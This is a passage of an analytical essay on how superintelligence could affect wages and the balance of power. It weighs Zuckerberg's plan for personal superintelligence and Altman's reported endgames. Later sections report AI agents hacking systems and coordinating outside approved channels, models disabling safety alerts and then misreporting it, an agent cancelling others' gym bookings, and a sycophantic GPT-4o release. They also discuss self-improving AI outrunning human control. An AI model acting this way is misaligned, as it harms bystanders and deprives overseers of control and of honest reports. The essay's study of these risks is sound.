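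A worker on $5 an hour may still be able to buy more of some things than before. The product now costs about $5 to make, and if competition brings its price down to that level, an hour's pay buys one unit, compared with half a unit before any automation, when she earned $10. But her landlord has no reason to cut the rent to match, and she now earns half as many dollars. Her living standard depends on how much of her spending goes on things that machines make cheaply. Her bargaining power falls either way, because the firm can use the machine if she asks for $6.

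### Would scarce compute protect jobs?

Zuckerberg responds in Meta's August essay that even the most capable AI will have limited compute, so using it for one purpose means giving up another. If AI can invent extremely valuable things, he argues, it will make more sense to use it for that than to automate existing jobs. In the formula, if invention makes compute ten times as valuable, r rises to $5,000 and the ceiling on the wage rises to $50. The worker could then earn a good living from a job that a machine could do.

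But a tenfold fall in q brings the ceiling back to $5. Any way of getting the same work out of less compute lowers q, and recent progress has been very fast. Forethought estimates that each unit of computing power can run ten times as many AI systems of a given ability each year as the year before, which would mean q falls tenfold a year. At that pace, compute would have to become ten times as valuable every year to keep the ceiling in place. Such progress can't continue forever, but Zuckerberg gives no reason to expect the value of compute to keep up with it.

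Invention may even make the problem worse. More efficient AI and cheaper chips would be among the most profitable things for a superintelligence to invent, and both lower the cost of replacing a worker. The argument also fits badly with the same essay's promise of free superintelligence for billions of people and the lowest possible price for the rest, because scarce compute protects jobs only while it is expensive. Zuckerberg could reply that planning a family's meals takes far less compute than replacing a full-time employee, so the first could be cheap while the second stayed costly. That is reasonable until q falls far enough.

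The economics writer Noah Smith (2024) makes the same argument in more detail in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He bases it on comparative advantage, the principle that people should do what they are best at relative to the other things they could do. A venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary still employs the secretary, because typing would take time away from deals. Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at everything, but argues that people could keep well-paid jobs even then.

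In his example, some amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value in a one-hour medical appointment, or $2,000 in an hour of electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 in the same appointment. The AI is five times better at medicine, but using it there would give up the extra $1,000 it could produce in engineering, so the human doctor still sees the patient.

If AI doctors then improve until each appointment needs a tenth of the compute, the same compute handles ten appointments worth $10,000 in total. That is more than it would earn in engineering, so the compute goes to medicine and the human doctor loses her job. If AI engineers also improve tenfold, the compute is worth $20,000 in engineering and her job is safe again. She therefore keeps her job only as long as AI's more valuable uses improve about as fast as its use in medicine. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*,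 a reply to Smith, objects more generally that his model's simplifying assumptions fail in a world of very strong AI.

Smith denies that abundant compute would undermine his argument. More AI makes society richer, he says, and a richer society has ever more valuable things for AI to do, so using AI for one task always means giving up another valuable use. Restrepo (2025), who has advised Anthropic on economics since May 2025, explains in *We Won't be Missed* why this may not protect the doctor. Suppose that AI did all the engineering and people did all the medicine, and that compute then grew a thousandfold. The world would have vastly more bridges and power stations but the same number of medical appointments. An extra appointment would be worth far more than an extra bridge, so the owners of compute would move some of it into medicine.

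The theory of comparative advantage comes from international trade, and Restrepo points out that it never required both countries to specialise completely. AI would be like a very large country trading with a very small one, where the large country makes both goods and its costs set their prices.

Compute is still scarce by one rough measure. Restrepo cites an estimate that all the world's computers together can perform about 10^21 operations per second, while a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18. The computers therefore equal between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, in a world of about eight billion people. If computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate that Forethought estimates, it would match all human brains combined in about 12 to 17 years. More efficient AI would shorten that time, and shortages of chip factories or energy could lengthen it. Smith adds that the cost of a chip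 factory has tended to double every four years.

Scarce compute could still make the transition much easier to live through. In Restrepo's model, if compute is the main limit, firms automate each task only when they have enough compute to make it worthwhile. Total wages rise throughout, and the pay of particular groups falls for a while but never drops suddenly. If compute is plentiful and the limit is what AI can do, firms automate a task as soon as a new method works, and the pay of people who did that task can collapse at once. Zuckerberg's argument is therefore better evidence for a gradual transition than for an "abundance of jobs" at the end of it.

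Smith has also become more explicit about his conditions. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* two years later, he wrote that good jobs for everyone are possible but not guaranteed, and that they require some limit on AI that doesn't apply to people. Energy and land don't meet this condition, because people need them too, and the owners of AI could bid up their prices until many people couldn't afford fuel or food. He therefore wants laws to stop data centres from using too much of either. Company leaders who find his argument reassuring may like this proposal less, because it would restrict what they can build.

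### The tasks that hold up the rest

Workers would have a more durable source of income if there were always some tasks that machines couldn't do. When the machine did task A for nothing, the firm still couldn't make more than one unit for each hour of task B, so the value of the product went to the people who did task B. Economists call such a task a bottleneck or a weak link. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) gives the example of a desktop computer, which today has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s. Its user isn't 100 million times as productive, because she still does part of the work at human speed.

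Prices reinforce the effect, because when machines make something cheaper, people tend to spend a smaller share of their income on it and a larger share on whatever machines can't do. The economist William Baumol described this in 1967 as a "cost disease", since the slow-changing parts of the economy become relatively more expensive, but it benefits the people who work in them. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* points out that households spend far less on computers and software than on restaurant meals, though computers do an enormous amount of work.

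Aghion and colleagues show how this can keep the labour share high. With one convenient assumption about how badly the economy needs each task, their formula becomes

capital's income / labour's income = (b / (1 − b))² / (K / L)

where b is the fraction of tasks that machines do and K / L is the amount of capital per worker. Automation raises capital's share, while building more machines lowers it by making their output cheap. Suppose machines do half of all tasks and there are two units of capital per worker. The ratio is 1 to 2, so workers get two thirds of income. If machines then do 90% of tasks, workers still get two thirds if capital per worker has risen to 162 units. If it has risen only to 20 units, they get about a fifth.

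In the main case Aghion and colleagues study, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. People do a shrinking share of the tasks, but some always remain for them. Capital's share of income settles at about one third, and workers keep receiving about two thirds of a growing income.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), Jones and Tonetti find that machines' productivity within a given task has historically grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's, though they call their numbers preliminary. A Princeton summary of their work (2026) describes three long-run outcomes. Labour's share of income falls to zero if machines eventually do every task, and capital's share falls to zero if people keep some tasks permanently. If the human tasks shrink but never quite disappear, capital gets about a third, as in the older model. In all three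 cases, weak links delay explosive growth by decades.

Workers' income in the distant future therefore depends on a few tasks at the edge of what machines can do. We can't learn from history which tasks those are, because no past machine could do nearly all cognitive work. Such a machine would remove most of the weak links that protected office workers, though some physical ones might remain.

### Wages that rise and then collapse

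Korinek and Suh ask what happens on the way to full automation. In their model, workers earn more than the machines that could replace them only while capital is plentiful enough compared with the tasks it can do:

K / L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

Here Φ is the fraction of tasks that machines can do. With ten units of capital per unit of labour, the condition fails once machines can do ten elevenths of all tasks, or about 91%. In the paper's illustration, wages rise steeply until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before that share reaches 91%. Someone who judged the technology when it could do 80% of tasks would have seen wages growing faster than ever. Handloom weavers were in a similar position in 1795, before power looms spread.

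Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | Assumption | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
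| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take many tasks, but a long tail stays human | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The 5 and 20 years come from a guess by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton in May 2023, so they aren't findings of the model. The size of the collapse also depends on the parameters. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, the wage starts at about 1.4 units of output and ends at 0.5, a fall of almost two thirds, while output grows by 18% a year.

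The fourth scenario is worrying because wages fall even though people keep important work throughout it. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) argues that wages can fall without full automation if automation happens too quickly. Displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks before investors have built enough machines to make those workers scarce again. A wage recovery after nine years would come too late for many people in their late fifties.

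A government could prevent the collapse by slowing automation. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, a government that wanted the fastest wage growth would start to hold automation back in year 14, and wages would keep rising. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would give up almost all the output it could have had. That loss would give the owners of AI a strong reason to campaign against the restriction, and other countries a strong reason not to copy it.

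Invention can also revive wages, which is the best formal support for Zuckerberg's faith in it. Korinek and Suh find that if machines automate research as well, technology improves so quickly that an hour of human work becomes more valuable, even after wages have collapsed to the machine's level. Restrepo's equations imply something similar. If AI already does nearly all the work, and compute grows by 30% a year and technology by 10%, wages are 2.6 times as high after ten years. Output is about 36 times as high, so workers' share of income falls to about a fourteenth of what it was.

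Scarce natural resources have the opposite effect. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource, such as land or minerals, that earns 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario. They expect both forces to matter but don't claim to know which would be stronger.

### Could workers as a group end up poorer?

Restrepo argues that workers as a group can't lose from AGI, which seems to contradict the collapse in Korinek and Suh's model. He imagines some workers setting up a zone without AGI, where they produce everything as they did before and earn what they used to earn. If the new economy paid workers less in total, they could do better by leaving it, so in a competitive economy total wages must be at least as high as before.

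The argument works only if people in the zone can get everything else they need on the same terms as before. Restrepo's starting economy has no compute, and people's skills are its only scarce resource. Workers today also need tractors, buildings and land. In Korinek and Suh's calibration, full automation roughly triples the return on capital, so workers who left would pay about three times as much to rent their tools. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AGI economy for other scarce resources. He thinks the harm would be limited, because AGI would also help expand the supply of things like energy.

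Even on his hopeful assumptions, some individuals lose badly. A surgeon earns a high wage now partly because few people can do what she does. Once AI can do all of her tasks, her pay drops to the cost of the compute that would replace her, and she has no more valuable task to move to.

Restrepo also explains which jobs might survive. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, and suggests producing food and energy, running supply chains and doing science as examples. AI eventually does all such work, though people may do some of it too. He calls other work supplementary because growth can continue without more of it, and suggests hospitality, crafts, literature and academic economics as examples.

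Fortune reported that, according to Restrepo, most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. His paper treats this only as an "intriguing possibility". A supplementary job stays human when so many people are available to do it that their pay stays below the cost of the compute that could replace them. Labour's share of income goes to zero as the rest of the economy grows. He ends by comparing this economy with today's, which would collapse if half of us stopped working, and writes, "In the AGI world, we would not be missed." A strike would then threaten very little, so workers could be paid more than today and still have almost no bargaining power.

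### The comparison with horses

In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses. He expected people to become less important in production, as horses had when farmers bought tractors.

New machines increased demand for horses at first. The United States had about 4 million horses and mules in 1840 and more than 20 million in 1900. Railways took over long journeys, but horses still hauled goods to and from the stations, so more trains meant more work for them. The number peaked at around 26 million in the 1910s. Tractors, lorries and cars then took over the short journeys and the farm work, and by 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules were left. Aghion and colleagues cite research that describes the change on American farms as gradual, lasting from 1910 to 1960.

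Comparative advantage didn't save the horses. They were still better at pulling things than at anything else, but, as Smith explains, they took up city land and people's time, which their owners could use more profitably in other ways. A wage ceiling can fall below the cost of living. Once a tractor could do a horse's work for less than it cost to keep the horse, farmers stopped replacing their horses. If the ceiling for people were $5 an hour and a modest life cost $10 an hour, nothing in the labour market would make up the difference.

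Unlike horses, people own things, vote, and are the customers for whom the economy produces. Being customers protects them less than it seems to. A company can't profit by paying people it doesn't need so that they can buy its products, because most of the money would go to other companies. Customers also need an income, and people who could no longer earn a living would depend on what they owned or on what voters could secure from the government. It is uncertain how long their votes would retain that power.

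### Work that people might keep

If superintelligence arrives before capable robots, physical work becomes a bottleneck. A building firm could get its designs, permits and accounts almost free and would still need bricklayers. Korinek and Suh note that some things people do without effort, such as walking over rough ground, require a lot of computation. Pay for electricians and care workers might therefore rise. But former office workers would also look for these jobs. If half the workforce did cognitive work and all of those workers switched, the number of people available for physical work would double. And a superintelligence could help design better robots, so physical workers might be protected for only a few years.

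Care is harder to judge. Restrepo thinks that enough compute could make up for the lack of a human touch. He imagines an AI therapist as skilled as the best in the world and available at any hour, and asks whether anyone would insist on a human one. He also asks whether parents would refuse better treatment for a sick child because a machine provided it, and few would. But an old man who wants company in the afternoon may want another person to choose to spend time with him. In that case, no amount of compute can replace the visitor, and the wage ceiling doesn't apply.

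Many jobs combine both kinds of work. Econlib gives the example of radiologists. AI has surpassed them at reading chest X-rays, but they also talk to patients, coordinate with other doctors and judge whether an abnormality needs treatment. Those tasks keep them employed now, but most are cognitive, and a superintelligence could do them unless the patient or the law required a person.

The law may well require a person to do some jobs. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work, such as that of judges, lawmakers and priests, that a society may reserve for people even when machines could do it. In their model, labour stays scarce and wages keep growing if there are enough of these jobs. But they note that such jobs might not last. If AI judges proved much fairer than human ones, a defendant could reasonably demand an AI judge, and if robots became hard to tell from people, employers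 could use them unnoticed. Requiring a person's signature may also create less work than it seems to, since one engineer could sign a thousand designs she has hardly read.

Some customers will prefer people to machines. Computers have been able to beat the world chess champion since 1997, but fans still watch human players. Few players earn a good living from chess, though, so it is better evidence that this preference can survive than that it could employ millions.

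Such preferences could still support high pay if society became rich enough. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output and workers receive 60. If AI raises output to 1,000 and customers spend a tenth of their income on work that only people can provide, workers receive 100. The labour share falls from 60% to 10%, but total pay rises by two thirds. If customers spend only a hundredth of their income on such work, workers receive 10. We don't know which fraction is closer to what people would spend.

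### Who would own the machines?

How much a falling labour share harms people depends on their other income. Two households each earn $50,000 a year from work. The first also receives $2,000 a year from investments, and the second receives $50,000. If AI halves wages and triples investment income, the average income of the two households rises by more than a third, but the first household's income falls from $52,000 to $31,000 while the second's rises from $100,000 to $175,000.

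Most households are more like the first. The richest tenth of American households own more than 80% of household-owned shares, and the poorer half of the world's people own about 2% of its wealth. Smith is optimistic about jobs but still worries that doctors and hairdressers might get a 10% raise while a few owners of AI become unimaginably rich.

Restrepo suggests two ways to share the income from compute. A government could tax it to pay everyone a basic income, or treat compute as a public resource, like land, and distribute the earnings. Alaska already does something similar with oil. It has invested part of its oil revenue since the 1970s, and since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend, whether or not they work.

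Ownership of this kind could raise living standards as much as wages do, and would leave people free to spend their time as they liked. But a dividend gives people less bargaining power than working for an employer who needs them. In 2016 Alaska's governor roughly halved the state's dividend to help with a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut.

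## Would giving everyone a superintelligence keep power in balance?

People who live on a dividend need a way to stop a government or company from cutting it. In Meta's August essay, Zuckerberg proposes giving everyone their own superintelligence so that nobody becomes powerful enough to ignore everyone else. He told a reporter that he worries more about centralisation than about any of the specific risks others talk about, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

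He thinks that because people want different things, no single system could serve them all, so it's a mistake to try to build one benevolent superintelligence. He looks instead to democracies, where people with competing interests keep one another in check. If everyone had a capable agent, people could check one another as well as companies and governments.

The main appeal of this plan is that it doesn't require anyone to be especially wise or good. *Superintelligence* (Goertzel, 2015) describes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument for the opposite approach, which is to regulate advanced AI heavily and perhaps restrict it to a small group of government-approved researchers. Somebody would then have to choose and monitor those researchers.

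But a balance of power doesn't always protect the weak. When James Madison wrote in 1788 that ambition must counteract ambition, he was defending a constitution that gave each branch of government specific powers to block the others. European diplomacy had no such rules, and between 1772 and 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria kept the balance among themselves by dividing up Poland.

### A superb lawyer on each side

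Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court without deserving to. If everyone had one, he argues, justice would be fairer than it is today, when one side often has much more skill and money.

Giving everyone a superintelligence could narrow some imbalances of power. In American eviction cases, more than 80% of landlords have a lawyer and only about 4% of tenants do. A tenant who gets good legal advice for the first time gains much more than a landlord who replaces a good lawyer with a superb one.

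The example assumes both lawyers are equally good and can use the same amount of compute. Suppose a tenant claims $20,000 and both sides know she has a 70% chance of winning, so the claim is worth $14,000 on average. If a trial would cost each side $3,000, she will settle for anything above $11,000 and the landlord will pay anything up to $17,000. The midpoint is $14,000, which is what the claim is worth. If AI cuts only the landlord's costs to zero, he won't pay more than $14,000, and the midpoint drops to $12,500. If AI cuts both sides' costs to zero, they can agree only on $14,000.

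Equally good lawyers therefore produce the fair figure, as Zuckerberg expects. But when a trial costs nothing, neither side saves money by settling, so the courts may fill up. In *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, Daly warns that machines could file endless motions and demands for documents, and that this might produce "automated attrition" instead of justice. Judges could use AI to keep up, but someone would still have to decide how much a machine may file.

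Big organisations also have advantages that a better lawyer can't remove. In 1974 the legal scholar Marc Galanter pointed out that parties who often go to court can settle the cases that might set a precedent against them and fight the ones they expect to win. For example, a landlord with 10,000 flats can do this, but a tenant with one deposit at stake can't.

### When does defence beat attack?

Zuckerberg's next example is computer security. He argues that if only one person had a cybersecurity superintelligence, that person could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, people would use it to fix every system's weaknesses.

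Equal tools give defenders an advantage. If a hospital and an attacker run the same model with the same compute, they will tend to find the same flaws, so a hospital that searches first and repairs the flaws it finds leaves the attacker few to exploit. Zuckerberg notes that companies have already used open models to repair flaws after security incidents. Chan and Ortutay report that Matt Lane of Fight for the Future also thinks shared access to open-source AI will help protect things like voting systems.

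The hospital loses this advantage if the attacker has more compute. Suppose the hospital's search misses ten flaws, and a better-funded attacker has a 20% chance of finding each one. The attacker's chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.8^10 = 89%

The hospital also has to install its repairs. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for the flaw that the WannaCry attack exploited two months later. The attack still disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England, because many computers didn't have the fix.

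Zuckerberg wants police and armed forces to have more compute than criminals and sometimes better models, and he wants AI companies to give the government early versions of new models before their public release. That may be sensible security policy, but it would leave the state with more superintelligence than any citizen. He says governments should restrict people's access only when "truly required". Since citizens wouldn't have equal AI, something else would have to hold governments to that limit.

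Biological attacks are harder still to defend against, because people can't be protected as quickly as software can be updated. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* objects that Zuckerberg never explains how his plan would handle an engineered pandemic. Its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Zuckerberg proposes controlling dangerous materials, approving cures faster and changing course if harmful examples emerge. He says that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and that this has rarely become a significant problem. But few people have had the skill to do it, and his plan would give that skill to everyone.

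### The same adviser for every business

In Zuckerberg's business example, a single firm with superintelligence outcompetes all others, but if everyone has it, the economy becomes more dynamic and more broadly prosperous. He assumes that the winner would differ from the losers mainly in intelligence.

If every firm had the same brilliant adviser, other advantages would matter more. Suppose a village bookshop and Amazon both ask for the best possible plan. The bookshop may get an equally clever plan, but Amazon can carry out its plan with warehouses, cash and records of what millions of customers bought, which the bookshop lacks. Warehouses and customer records are complements to good advice, so they become more valuable when good advice becomes easy to get.

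On the other hand, large firms owe some of their strength to expertise. They can afford lawyers, analysts and programmers, and a superintelligence could give a small firm much the same help for very little money. Zuckerberg is probably right that more people would start businesses. These businesses would gain bargaining power in industries where expertise was the main obstacle, such as design or accounting, but much less in industries that rely on expensive equipment.

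### The auction for more compute

Each of Zuckerberg's examples works best if everyone has equal compute, but his plan for free versions and an auction wouldn't provide that. He hasn't published the auction's rules. In one common type of auction, every winner pays the highest losing bid.

Suppose 100 hours of computing are for sale. A bank wants 80 hours and would pay up to $40 for each. A landlord's law firm wants 20 and would pay up to $30, while a tenants' association wants 10 but can afford only $4. The bank and the law firm get all the hours at $4 each. The tenants are left with only the free version, even though Zuckerberg has kept his promise to charge the lowest possible price.

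For many purposes, the free version would be enough. Someone planning dinner doesn't need to out-think anyone. Extra compute matters more in a contest, and chess gives a rough idea of how much. A traditional rule of thumb is that a chess program gains about 60 rating points each time its computing power doubles. The rating system predicts the stronger side's score from the difference in ratings, d:

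expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A program would score about 72% with seven times its opponent's compute and about 91% with a hundred times. OpenAI reported a sevenfold gap between its typical power user and its typical user. Modern programs draw so many of their games that extra compute now helps less. There may be a similar limit on how much extra compute helps in lawsuits, but nobody knows how high it is.

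An auction for compute doesn't have to favour the rich. Since 2005 the charity Feeding America has let food banks bid for truckloads of food with an artificial currency, and it gives more of the currency to food banks that serve more poor people. Meta or a government could give every person the same monthly budget of credits to bid for compute. Bids would then depend on how much people want compute rather than how wealthy they are, though Meta would have to give up much of the income from the auction.

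### What the internet did to power

Zuckerberg writes that his plan follows the tradition of putting supercomputers and the internet in everyone's pockets. Many writers of the 1990s expected those inventions to disperse power. George Gilder predicted in 1990 that networked computers would break the hold of the few companies that controlled television. In 1995 Nicholas Negroponte of MIT wrote that the digital age would triumph partly because it was decentralising and empowering. The lawyer Eugene Volokh predicted the same year that control over what people read would pass from publishers to writers and readers. In 1996 John Perry Barlow told the world's governments that they had no sovereignty online.

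They were largely right about what individuals would be able to do. In May 2020 a 17-year-old, Darnella Frazier, filmed the murder of George Floyd on her phone and posted the video. The police had described his death as a medical incident, and her video helped convict the officer who killed him. A witness in 1990 would have needed a camera crew to film it and a television station willing to broadcast it.

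But a few companies soon stood between writers and readers again. A federal court found in 2024 that Google handled about 90% of American internet searches and had illegally maintained its monopoly. More than three billion people use one of Meta's apps every day. In January 2021 Facebook and Twitter suspended the accounts of a sitting American president. Whether or not the suspensions were right, Volokh's readers would hardly have expected two companies to have that power.

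Computers became cheap and widespread, but the big networks were still very hard to leave, partly because people join the networks their friends already use. Ten members can form 45 pairs, while a hundred can form 4,950, so a network with ten times the members offers about a hundred times as many possible connections.

A chatbot's usefulness depends less on what other people use, since it can answer a question just as well if your friends prefer a different chatbot. Personal agents might be harder to leave, because after five years an agent would have information about its user's health, finances and family that the user might not be able to take to a competitor.

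Competition can also weaken large platforms. In November 2025 a federal judge ruled that the government had not proved that Meta had a monopoly in social networking, largely because of competition from TikTok. This supports Zuckerberg's belief that competitors check one another, but the competitor that checked Meta was another company with over a billion users.

### Many models, few data centres

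The best current evidence for dispersed power comes from open-weight models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that these models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model that can run on a personal computer, on the day Zuckerberg published his essay. The price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, OpenAI's 2022 chatbot model, also fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens in about two years, according to Stanford's AI Index.

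A four-month delay hardly matters to a tenant disputing a deposit, but it matters more in a contest between companies or countries. Zuckerberg himself writes that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable", and by that standard the owners of closed models are still well ahead. Open-weight models also exist only because the companies that train them choose to publish them, and Meta has only just resumed doing so.

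Control of data centres is much more concentrated than access to models. Although anyone can download a model, few organisations can afford to run millions of copies of it. Meta told investors to expect capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion this year, according to Daly. OpenAI's Stargate project involves 10 gigawatts of computing capacity and a $500 billion investment, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026).

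Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades arguing for decentralised AI, agrees with Zuckerberg's goal but thinks he has confused a balance of power among a system's users with a balance of power over the system (summarised in Shimabukuro, 2026). If everyone's agent ran on Meta's computers, Meta could change every agent at once. Electricity customers in a similar position eventually got price controls and a supplier with a duty to serve them.

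Zuckerberg agrees that he shouldn't decide alone how Meta deploys superintelligence. He would let the company's independent directors approve the safety criteria for new models, but Daly points out that Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes that elect those directors. Zuckerberg also promises a private mode in which even Meta couldn't see what people tell their agents. At the time of the essay, Meta's policies let it train AI on nearly every conversation with its assistant, Axios reported, though the company had recently added an incognito mode.

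### Electricity has no goals

A power company could cut off its customers, but electricity didn't pursue objectives. An AI agent does, at least in the sense that someone gives it an objective and it works out the steps. In 2026 some agents took steps that nobody had authorised. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in August that OpenAI agents had broken into another company's systems during a test and coordinated on a message board that OpenAI hadn't approved. In October two OpenAI models switched off safety alerts while repairing a system and then described their actions inaccurately, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026). Investigators hadn't yet explained why.

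An agent can cause harm while pursuing a dull goal such as a good test score, so these incidents don't show that AI systems want power. But Zuckerberg expects many separate agents to check one another, and in METR's case agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart worked together. Those agents all came from one company, whereas Zuckerberg would like several companies to build models with different values. That might make such cooperation less likely, but nobody has tested this with systems far more capable than people.

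Some critics compare superintelligence to a more capable species. Chimpanzees are stronger than people for their size, but people think better, so the chimpanzees' future now depends on what people want. They argue that if machines came to think far better than people, our future would depend on the machines' goals. Altman took a similar view in a 2017 blog post quoted in Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*. He wrote that two species that both want to be dominant "are going to have conflict", and he hoped that people would merge with AI.

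If the comparison holds, a balance of power among superintelligences wouldn't necessarily help people. Human companies and governments compete and check one another, but the forests where chimpanzees live keep shrinking, and probably fewer than 300,000 chimpanzees remain in the wild.

The comparison has a serious weakness, because chimpanzees didn't build us. Developers decide what an AI system learns, and they can test it and discard versions that behave badly. An AI system also has no ancestors that competed for food and mates, so it won't necessarily have a drive to dominate. Critics reply that developers can select only for behaviour they can observe, and that more money and compute would help an AI system achieve almost any goal.

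Others, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, expect AI to remain a tool rather than become a rival. Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, doubts that competition would allow this. According to Futurism, he argued in 2025 that a company would need extremely restrictive rules to keep such AI as a mere complement to people, and would lose out to companies without those rules.

The economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research thinks superintelligence has been around for thousands of years, because he uses the word for anything that can do what no person can do alone, including corporations, democracies and religions. In Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he argues that digital systems become dangerous when engineers separate them from people, because the systems lose the feedback that would keep them stable. He admires Japanese factories that told workers enough about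 the whole production process for them to improve their own part of it.

Weyl gives good advice about how to build AI, but his examples are less clearly reassuring. By the early nineteenth century, the East India Company had an army of about 200,000 and ruled much of India for its shareholders' profit. Parliament took over its territory in 1858. Yet even the company needed soldiers and clerks, who could mutiny or resign, a weakness that a superintelligence wouldn't have if it needed no staff.

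### Does popularity prove that an agent is safe?

In response to worries about AI's goals, Zuckerberg argues that people won't adopt agents they don't trust, and won't trust agents that act against their interests. He concludes that if billions of people are using and scrutinising personal agents, developers will have solved the problem of aligning agents with individuals' interests.

The argument depends on how well people can recognise a bad agent. Suppose half of the agents on offer serve their users. If people adopt 90% of the good ones and only 5% of the bad ones, about 95% of the agents in use will be good. But if the bad ones are convincing and people adopt 80% of them, only about 53% of the agents in use will be good. A user can tell whether a recipe worked, but it's much harder to know whether financial advice slightly favoured an advertiser. A more capable agent could also be better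 at seeming trustworthy.

Daly replies that billions of people used Facebook too, and that "adoption only proves adoption." Cigarettes also had hundreds of millions of loyal users while killing them.

An episode at OpenAI supports both sides. In April 2025 the company released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and praised their bad ideas. Users complained within days and OpenAI withdrew it, so scrutiny by millions of people worked. But users' approval had also helped cause the problem, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on their thumbs-up ratings, and people in early trials had seemed to like it.

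An agent can also serve its user well while harming other people. An Australian man asked his agent to book him into gym classes, and it hacked the booking system and cancelled other people's reservations, according to 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence*. If every member had such an agent, the agents might check one another, as Zuckerberg expects, but the gym would have no working booking system. The gym would need rules for all the agents and someone to enforce them.

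### One per cent of the world's compute

Zuckerberg concedes that a self-improving AI system could upset the whole balance. He writes that such a system might find ways to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. If it runs on a fraction f of the world's compute and uses it m times as efficiently as everyone else, its share of the world's machine intelligence is

m × f / (m × f + 1 − f)

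If m is 100, a system running on 1% of the world's compute has slightly more than half of the total, and one running on 5% has 84%.

Zuckerberg's solution is for Meta and its allies to build enough compute to put some into self-improvement while people direct the "significant majority" of intelligence. If that means two thirds, and m is 100, self-improving systems could use only about 0.5% of the world's compute. But he also writes that any lab that doesn't let its AI direct "a substantial amount" of compute towards self-improvement will fall behind, and it's hard to see how labs could do that and still leave people directing most of the intelligence.

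The balance returns if everyone gets the improvement. When all systems become 100 times as efficient, a system with 1% of the compute again has 1% of the intelligence. The balance therefore depends heavily on how quickly discoveries spread. A four-month delay may be tolerable while people do most of the research, but it could be decisive if an AI system improved itself a hundredfold in that time.

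Zuckerberg hopes that several labs will reach self-improvement at about the same time and that their systems will keep one another in check. But he admits that there may be no way to expect such systems to be benevolent. If one system shows signs of harmful behaviour, he wants the labs to "coordinate and adjust appropriately". They would have to do this during a race in which, he says, even a two-month lead is very valuable. Platformer reported that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, asked the American government to develop a framework for slowing AI development.

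### Altman's three endgames

Altman shares Zuckerberg's fear of concentrated power. "We can choose to either empower people or concentrate power," he said in Delhi in February, according to CiOL's *Sam Altman says early superintelligence could arrive by 2028* (2026), though he acknowledged that spreading control has risks too. But The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI, Including One Where a Single Firm*, citing two people familiar with the meeting, reports that in October he described three possible endgames for superintelligence to OpenAI's employees. None of them involved giving everyone a superintelligence and letting people check one another. These endgames aren't official OpenAI strategy.

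- An international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, would audit the most powerful systems before release and control how much compute the world uses. Altman reportedly prefers this, and OpenAI had proposed something similar in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023).
- The main AI labs would merge into one organisation, like the European physics laboratory CERN. Altman called this the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis.
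- One developer would build a self-improving AI system first and use its economic power to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. Altman named this after Eliezer Yudkowsky and said, "Obviously I think that one's terrible."

Naming Yudkowsky here is a little unfair. In 2022 he gave burning all the world's GPUs as an example of how someone might stop rival projects, but said it wasn't what he would actually do. He now argues for an international ban on building superintelligence.

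Altman also told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to its competitors, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*. He expects the company to choose within a year which path to support. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up an industry body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Infobae reported that Meta and Nvidia oppose it, saying it would protect the three largest labs from smaller competitors. The founders haven't agreed on whether the body should test models itself.

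Altman and Zuckerberg differ partly because Altman treats loss of control to AI as a separate danger from concentrated power, as in his September post. Zuckerberg sees an AI system that escapes control as one more party with too much power, and wide distribution as the remedy for both dangers. But a remedy for one can make the other worse. Once billions of people have copies of a model, no company can monopolise it, but nobody can withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous. International inspectors might be able to stop a dangerous model, but whoever controlled them would gain a great deal of power.

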